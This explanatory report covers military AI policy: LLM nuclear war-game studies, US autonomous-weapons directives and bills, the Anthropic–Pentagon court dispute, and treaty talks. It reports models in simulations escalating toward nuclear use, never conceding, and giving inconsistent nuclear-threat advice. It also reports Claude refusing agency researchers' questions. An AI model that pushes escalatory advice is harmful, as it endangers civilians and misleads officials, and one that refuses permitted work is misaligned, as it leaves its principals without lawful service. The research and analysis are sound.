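Restraint is not guaranteed, however. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace and bombed the drone's control site in Syria. Syrian air defences then brought down a crewed Israeli F-16, and Israel responded with a much larger wave of strikes.

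Leaders may also send drones where they would not send a pilot. The United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, where a comparable campaign by ground troops would have been politically very difficult. If, for example, 20% of crewed shootdowns led to retaliation but only 5% of drone shootdowns did, using drones would reduce retaliation only if enemies shot down fewer than four times as many drones as they would have crewed aircraft. Nobody has good figures for these rates, so it is hard to tell whether drones reduce retaliation overall.

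Automation could also calm a crisis by providing better information. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American U-2 aircraft photographed the Soviet missiles, which helped President Kennedy judge how long he had before they were ready. When a Soviet missile killed a U-2 pilot, Kennedy's advisers pressed him to retaliate. A drone could have taken the same photographs without putting a pilot at risk. Software that compares data from satellites and radars could expose a false alarm sooner. But if such software also helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second country might feel it had to launch them before they were destroyed.

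### Simulated crises with older models

Staff already use language models in war planning, so researchers have tested how these models act when they control imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, choose actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear or other extremely violent actions were rare.

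Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with human national security experts in a US-Chinese crisis without nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the study found that models' responses can be more aggressive than the experts' and shift when the scenario changes. Both studies are now mainly useful as history because the models they tested are several generations old.

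### The King's College London tournament

In the most widely reported experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic and conventional pressure to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a hidden score up to 1,000.

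The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Once a model reached the nuclear part of the ladder, each move had a 5 to 15% chance of an "accident" that made the move one to three steps higher. The opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it scored 450 or more | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
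|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Two, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | One, by choice |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. GPT-5.2 changed most between games with and without a deadline. It reached 450 in all of its games with a deadline and in 17% of those without one. The deadline games also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

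No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level moves, including signals, and after 18% of moves at the tactical threshold. King's own web summary, *Shall we play a game*, wrongly gives 25% as the figure for tactical nuclear use.

### What the 95% counts

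The widely quoted 95% is the share of games in which at least one side reached a score of 450, which Payne labels tactical nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the count as 20 of 21. The figure does not mean that models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of their decisions, and only three games ended in nuclear war.

The category is also slightly broader than its label, because it includes two higher-scoring options, 850 and 950, that threaten a strategic strike without carrying one out. A separate 95% figure in the study refers to games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and people have confused the two figures.

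An event that is uncommon on any one move can still occur in almost every game. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 9% chance of reaching 450, about 95% of games would include at least one such move. The real moves were not independent, but according to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an online forum, Payne's figures show that no model reached this level in more than 11% of its actions.

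Another objection in the same critique is that accidents could only make a model's action more escalatory, and that Payne's totals include them. The objection is fair for all-out war, because in the two cases involving GPT-5.2, the model had chosen a lower option and the accident rule turned it into a full nuclear attack. It matters less for the finding that models did not concede, because no accident prevented them from conceding.

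Another explanation for that refusal is that the models were playing well under the game's rules. Escalation won territory, and the scoring did not count deaths. One scenario even included the instruction "Success requires decisive nuclear action".

### Weak evidence about states, better evidence about advisers

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers without giving the models a goal or a menu of moves. The models found ways out of the crisis, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot say whether goals, training or the form of the moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

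Training may well contribute to a model's tendency to escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, while much less of it covers how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model therefore learns mostly from the public statements.

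Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would fight a war. This is persuasive, because a real leader may fear for their family, hear objections from generals and allies, and telephone the enemy, whereas nothing happens to a model if a city in the game is destroyed. A model's choices are therefore weak evidence of what a state would do, particularly when models given the same crisis behave so differently from one another.

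The games are better evidence of what might happen if officials asked a model for advice. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 nuclear crisis scenarios in many versions and asked each question five times. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but they recommended threatening or using them in 8 to 23%, depending on the model. All five answers matched for only 43% of the questions. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another.

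Such inconsistency would be a serious fault in an adviser. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that advice at least once. Someone who already wanted to make the threat could keep asking until the model recommended it, then present that answer as independent support.

A model's advice can depend on the language used. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a one-move game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. The game deliberately left out any mention of civilians or morality, so nobody should expect these rates in a real crisis. But the results show that testing a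 model only in English could miss a large change in its advice in another language.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made a commitment of this kind; Israel and North Korea have not.

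The Lima statement rules out handing the final decision to a machine, but it is not a treaty and provides no way to check compliance. It also does not rule out using AI for early warning and advice. A leader who approved a model's recommendation within minutes would still comply with the statement's wording, even if software had produced both the warning and the list of options.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts. They are very similar, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or mentions weapons.

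Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the planned channel between the two governments to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home. The governments would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other.

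Even a well-designed channel helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. It is unclear whether the next round of the AI dialogue, due in November 2026, took place or whether the incident channel is working yet.

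## What do national rules and contracts require of human control?

No American statute requires a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. The main US rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that described the term as deliberately vague because the right level of human judgment depends on the circumstances. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the area, the kind of target and the time limit, then let the weapon choose among the targets it finds. This flexibility makes sense for missile defence, where an operator may have only a few seconds. It also lets officials claim to meet the standard with very little human involvement.

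The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revised version in January 2023, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first, and the head of acquisition for the second. Laboratory research and early experiments don't need this approval.

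A ship's missile defence and a drone that hunts people get very different treatment:

| Question | Ship's missile defence | Drone that hunts people |
|---|---|---|
| Has an operator selected the particular targets? | No, it fires at whatever meets its preset conditions | No, it attacks anyone who fits a profile |
| Is it autonomous? | Yes | Yes |
| Does an exemption apply? | Yes, if an operator supervises it | No |
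| Does it need senior review? | No | Yes, twice |
| Can anyone waive the review? | Not needed | Yes, the deputy secretary, for "urgent military need" |

The ship's system is exempt because it meets four conditions together: an operator can stop it, it defends a crewed vessel, it fires at objects, and it intercepts attacks that are very fast or too numerous to handle one by one. A similar exemption covers the defence of bases. The U.S. Department of Defense also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include some jammers. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

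All the exemptions for autonomous weapons are limited to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. This excludes the hunting drone, but the limit is not always clear. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave Breaking Defense the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire at them without senior officials' approval, although tanks usually have people inside. "Defending" is also a loose term for what a robot does when it has been sent into enemy territory.

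Another exemption covers bases defended by weapons located elsewhere. It applies only to operator-supervised weapons, which the directive defines as designed to let an operator intervene before they do unacceptable damage. Breaking Defense reads the exemption as allowing a weapon to keep firing after its supervisor loses contact. That reading is doubtful, because a weapon that routinely fired without contact would be hard to fit into the definition.

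### What the reviewers must see

For the hunting drone, the developers first have to show that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people who are not targets. The drone must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input. The reviewers also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

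Before the military fields the drone, reviewers must verify that completed tests covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators need suitable training and controls they can easily understand. Someone must also watch for changes in the drone's surroundings or data that could make it fail, and lawyers must complete a full review.

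A drone without a radio link would make this difficult because it could not ask for further input and would have to end its attack when it reached a limit. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A timer might satisfy the reviewers, but it would not prevent an attack on a farmer whom the drone mistook for a soldier in its first minute.

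The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and leaves the research and engineering office to set reliability thresholds. One group of reviewers could therefore require evidence from thousands of trials while another accepts 300.

If an operator selects each person the drone attacks, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, provided it has no autonomous mode. If it has one, the developers need approval even if commanders intend to leave that mode off. This is a useful safeguard because switching modes may take only a change to a software setting.

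The directive requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change so that they "substantially differ" from what officials approved, but it gives no measure of what counts as substantial. A drone unit that retrains its vision model every few weeks would have to judge this each time.

### Has any weapon been through the review?

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Either no programme had combined the features that require review, or officials had waived the requirement for any that did. In January 2023 members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked the Pentagon how it had used the process, and it replied that it could not comment on specific weapons.

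No public record identifies a weapon that has since received approval or a waiver. According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons. But the text would allow officials to approve one in secret. The 2019 statement is good evidence about the years before it, but it does not cover the drone programmes that have expanded quickly since 2023.

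Congress is now more likely to find out about waivers. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary can put details in a classified annex. The committees do not have to publish it.

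The notification rule also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by issuing a new one. But if a new directive exempted more weapons from review, officials would need fewer waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It requires the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that.

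It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Secondary reports conflict about whether it has issued a new version, and no text later than the 2023 version appears to be public. The update was still pending when Just Security examined it in late July. The memo of 30 November on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent describes it, does not mention a revision, but this is weak evidence because the memo concerns another subject. A revised directive could also exist without being public, as the targeting manual did for two months, so the 2023 version may no longer be in force.

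The administration argues that the Pentagon must move faster because technology and adversaries are outpacing its procedures. In September Hegseth complained that war was outpacing "the process to support it", The Straits Times reported. Ukraine and Russia do change their drones within weeks, and a year-long review could approve a weapon that jammers have already made useless. The yearly update is the strongest part of the plan. The previous revision came more than ten years after the original, and Horowitz attributed its timing to a bureaucratic deadline.

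The Pentagon could speed up reviews without weakening them by giving reviewers more staff, or by having them examine test results as they arrive instead of waiting for a complete file. It could also save time by requiring less evidence, which would be riskier. NSPM-11 refers to removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the effect depends on which barriers officials consider unnecessary.

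Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine veteran, raised this concern in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He warned that a hasty revision could lead to attacks on US troops, their allies or civilians in countries that host American forces. After such an incident, a host government might close its bases or airspace to the United States. He added that an enemy could exploit this by tricking a poorly tested weapon into attacking the wrong people.

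That last point is the most original in his letter, and it gives military planners a reason to care about safeguards even if they think only about winning. Decoys and stickers have fooled image-recognition software, so such manipulation is possible. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He had not seen a draft of the revision, so he was objecting to what it might do.

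### The Coons-Reed bill

The Pentagon can easily change its own directive. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, proposed by two senior Democratic senators, Coons and Reed (2026), would put much of the directive into law. The bill would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy as far as practicable, under human oversight.

In some ways the bill is stricter than the directive. Reviews would start before prototyping, and each approval would last three years. The bill would also cover AI that is not part of a weapon. It would ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and restrict using it to track or target people in the United States without a warrant.

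The bill is looser in other ways. The under secretary for research and engineering would review weapons alone before development, and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary for policy would lose the power to block a weapon. The exemption for defences against urgent or massed attacks would no longer be limited to bases and crewed vehicles.

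The bill also attempts to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", without much success. Its two levels only classify weapons by the danger they pose if they fail, with one for weapons that pose little or no risk to life and another for those that pose a moderate or high risk. The definition does not specify what a person must know, check or decide before a weapon attacks.

Another clause would exempt weapons that no operator continuously monitors, if the defence secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify Congress, and any of its defence committees could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The exemption is reasonable for machines that make fewer mistakes than people. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law, so a court might strike down the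 committees' veto.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of these rules in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted the text, which also draws on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon must record the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon must log failures and near misses.

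The records could be the most valuable part, because wreckage and video seldom show whether a person chose a target, and a reliable log could. The public might never see the log, but investigators and congressional committees could ask for it. The committee also assigned DOT&E to check these weapons. Hegseth had already cut that testing office, and the Pentagon was asking Congress to reduce the office's budget by two-thirds.

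Negotiators had not finished the defence bill by early December, so none of this is law.

### What Anthropic refused

While Congress debated what the law should require, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a company could set stricter limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

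Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on the substance than their dispute suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but current AI was not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in AI weapons operating without human involvement. The department objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out.

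The difference matters because Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass its review, so "all lawful purposes" could include the use that Anthropic refused. The Pentagon can also change the directive without asking Congress.

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. After the talks had failed, the US military used Claude to plan strikes on Iran, and officers approved the targets.

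### Two courts, two laws

In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, barring Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the department. Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

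In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco, finding the government's action in that case unlawful. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. In her view, they had no clear basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News report, quotes the decision.

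The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September in a case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains why the courts could reach opposite results. The law in the San Francisco case requires a bad motive by the supplier, and the appeals court accepted that Anthropic had none. The majority held that the 2018 law requires only a reasonable finding of risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

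The government had shown the judges that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also asserted that a possible Pentagon operation would breach its terms of use. The department argued that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The judges found that fear reasonable, and the deferential standard they applied did not require them to decide whether Claude would actually have failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law also requires malicious intent and does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

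Neither court decided whether the military may use autonomous weapons. Under the September ruling, however, a company that builds its limits into a model and says so openly could lose all its Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from working for the rest of the federal government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive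 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and the Pentagon may keep removing Claude in the meantime.

### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic, and published parts of the agreement. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, this clause may forbid very little.

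OpenAI says its protection is stronger than that, because its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later, weaker directive would not change what the contract requires. The company also keeps its own safeguards in place and supplies its models only through the cloud. The cloud restriction may be the more effective limit on weapons, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre. It would not stop the Pentagon from using such a model to recommend targets.

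Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, and so did Google, according to press reports in April. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations. Neither company has published its full contract, so these comparisons are provisional.

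On the available evidence, Anthropic wanted to set a limit of its own, while the others mostly accepted limits that depend on government rules. The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight a war. But that argument is weaker when the government's rules are unclear, secret or easy to change, and the current American rule on human judgment is all three. Company limits are a weak substitute for law because they bind only one supplier's product, and the Pentagon can buy another.

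### Britain, China and Russia

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the policy Britain's defence ministry published in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase, this does not specify how much involvement is needed. JSP 936, a more detailed directive of November 2024, requires each part of the ministry to make a senior officer responsible for its use of AI.

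The British government also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It is unclear how much this promise rules out, because the government has declined to adopt an official definition of "fully autonomous". The Royal Navy's Phalanx guns can select and fire at missiles by themselves, which makes them autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, so the British government evidently uses "fully autonomous" to mean something more independent.

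China has published diplomatic papers but no comparable procedure for approving its own weapons. In a 2022 paper for talks in Geneva, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the definition would cover very few weapons and would exclude a drone that hunts for targets but has a working abort command.

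Russia has told the same talks that people should keep control over weapons, but that each state should decide how. It has also described a defence ministry concept for weapons that use AI. Neither Russia nor China has published which officials must approve an autonomous weapon, what evidence they must see or what exemptions apply. Both may have internal rules, but outsiders have no published procedure for judging, for example, a Russian commander's decision to send out a V2U with no modem.

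## What does international law require, and why is there no treaty?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already applies to them. Most of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified that protocol, but it accepts that the most basic rules bind every state as custom. The rules apply to the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, so a commander cannot comply by leaving the decision to software.

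### One drone and three rules

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack army trucks on a 5 km stretch of road. The drone will search for up to an hour without a radio link and attack the first vehicle that matches its target profile. No civilians are on the road at launch, but families fleeing a nearby town may drive onto it later.

The rule of distinction allows attacks on enemy fighters and military objects, but not on civilians. The commander needs good grounds to believe that the drone can distinguish an army truck from a family's lorry. If it can't, and families are likely to arrive, the launch is probably an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful even if the drone hits an army truck. The same drone might be lawful on a road inside a fenced military zone. The rule also protects soldiers who surrender, but a drone that identifies targets only by the shape of a truck would not detect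 a crew waving a white flag.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This is hard to judge because the commander does not know which truck the drone will hit. Destroying an ammunition truck in open country may justify some risk to a farmer nearby, but destroying an empty truck beside a full bus would almost certainly not justify killing the passengers. A longer search also gives civilians more time to arrive. If they have a 5% chance of arriving in any ten-minute period, the chance that they arrive during a one-hour search is about 26%. The law sets no percentage at which a launch becomes unlawful.

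Attackers must take precautions, which are practical steps to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm, and cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The drone in this example cannot receive an order to cancel. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two, near a point that someone chose, while the drone may strike an hour later anywhere along the road.

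Jamming may make a radio link impractical. Even then, the commander could shorten the search, watch the road with another aircraft, or use a drone whose operator locks on to a truck before the link drops. If one of these options would work about as well, sending the drone to search by itself is hard to justify.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy. No international body checks the results, and governments seldom publish them.

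Lawyers might approve the truck-hunting drone for attacks on warships at sea but not on a road that civilians use. Their approval would not make a particular attack lawful, because they cannot know who will be on the road that day. Article 36 also leaves open how much a weapon must change before it counts as new, so frequent retraining causes the same difficulty as under the Pentagon's directive.

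Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that a UN draft described safeguards, including these reviews, as additions to states' legal obligations, although many states are already legally required to carry out the reviews. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) similarly criticised the draft for recommending reviews, testing and training without requiring them.

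### Who answers for a wrongful attack?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. The programmers did not choose the target and may have warned that the software makes mistakes. The commander did not know which target the weapon would attack. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to answer for unlawful killing.

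Defenders of the existing law reply that someone still decided to launch the drone. A commander who sent it knowing that families used the road every evening could be guilty of a war crime, as could an operator who knowingly entered an unlawful target profile, or a superior who knew about such attacks and did nothing to stop them. The state is also responsible for what its forces do, whether or not anyone intended the harm. In 2019 states at the UN talks agreed that humans must retain responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026), but that principle does not identify which human is responsible.

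To show there is a gap, critics need a realistic case in which an attack was unlawful but no person was sufficiently at fault. An honest mistake isn't enough, since the law doesn't treat every mistaken killing by a person as a crime either. The US military did not court-martial anyone for shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

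Critics have a stronger case when a weapon's errors are predictable only in aggregate. An army that uses a drone thousands of times may know that some attacks will hit the wrong target, but each commander could reasonably say a mistake had seemed unlikely. The officials who accepted the error rate may bear most of the blame, but a prosecutor would struggle to link them to any one death.

Defenders of existing law have to show that it can hold those responsible to account in practice. Investigators must be able to find out what the drone's settings were, and commanders must have understood its limits. Someone must also be willing to bring a case, which is often the main obstacle with ordinary weapons too. In some cases, there does seem to be a gap in individual criminal responsibility. The argument for a gap is much weaker for states, although a state at war rarely pays compensation while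 the fighting continues.

### What should a treaty ban?

Many governments favour two tiers of rules, according to Bruun and colleagues. The first would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and the second would restrict the rest. The dispute is mostly about which weapons belong in each tier.

| | What it wants to ban | How it would treat the rest | New binding rules? |
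|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people | Strict limits, including on targets | Yes |
| Stop Killer Robots | Weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control | Restrictions | Yes |
| United States | Weapons that existing law already forbids | National policy | Reluctant |
| Russia | Weapons that existing law already forbids | Each state decides how to control them | Opposed |
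| China | A narrow class of "unacceptable" weapons | Apparently few new limits | Has expressed readiness |

In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars, which are military however they are used. A bridge or a house can also become a lawful target because of how an army uses it, but a target profile is unlikely to capture the judgement needed to recognise this. The limit would allow a Harpy to attack an air-defence radar. It would rule out autonomous attacks on propane tanks at a petrol station, even if soldiers were refuelling there, and on civilian pick-up trucks that soldiers had borrowed. Some armies would consider the restriction on attacking such trucks a serious military disadvantage.

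A ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because predictability is a matter of degree and even a long run of successful tests does not rule out mistakes. A treaty would need to set a testing standard or let each state decide what counts as predictable enough.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants meaningful human control over the use of force. Campaigners favour this partly because formal approval can involve very little scrutiny, as when Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each name Lavender produced. But states don't agree on what makes control meaningful. A strict reading would require someone to analyse the situation throughout an attack, which would rule out many missile defences. Under a looser reading, a commander may only need to understand the weapon and limit its area, time and targets before launch.

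The chair of the UN talks, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, suggested "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise. Bruun and colleagues report that most states accepted this wording in 2025 but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think existing law implicitly requires such control, while the United States considers it useful guidance for complying with the law. Launching the truck-hunting drone without adequate control could therefore be unlawful in itself on the Austrian view, but on the American view it would be unlawful only if the launch broke a rule such as distinction or precautions.

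The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient. The three rules do cover weapons that nobody imagined in 1977, and a ban could exclude a future weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. But supporters of this view have to explain how states will apply such general rules consistently when national reviews are secret and governments disagree about how much human control the law already requires. Russia has also been open about giving human control less weight. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that his country's priorities were "somewhat different".

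China may be less open to a treaty than it appears, because on a narrow reading of its 2022 definition of "unacceptable" weapons, it could support a ban and give up very little.

### The talks before 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members approved informal discussions in 2013 and held three meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017. At the previous review conference, in 2021, governments only extended the group's work by a year, as Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* reported.

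In 2023 governments asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected possible wording in a "rolling text". Bruun and colleagues describe long arguments over two words in it, "lethal" and "identify". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on calling the weapons "lethal", while most states feared this would leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and attack them, to exclude guided missiles. Others thought selection already included identification. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, kept both words.

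Forty-two states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft by September 2025. In December the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

### From the summit in Spain to the vote in New York

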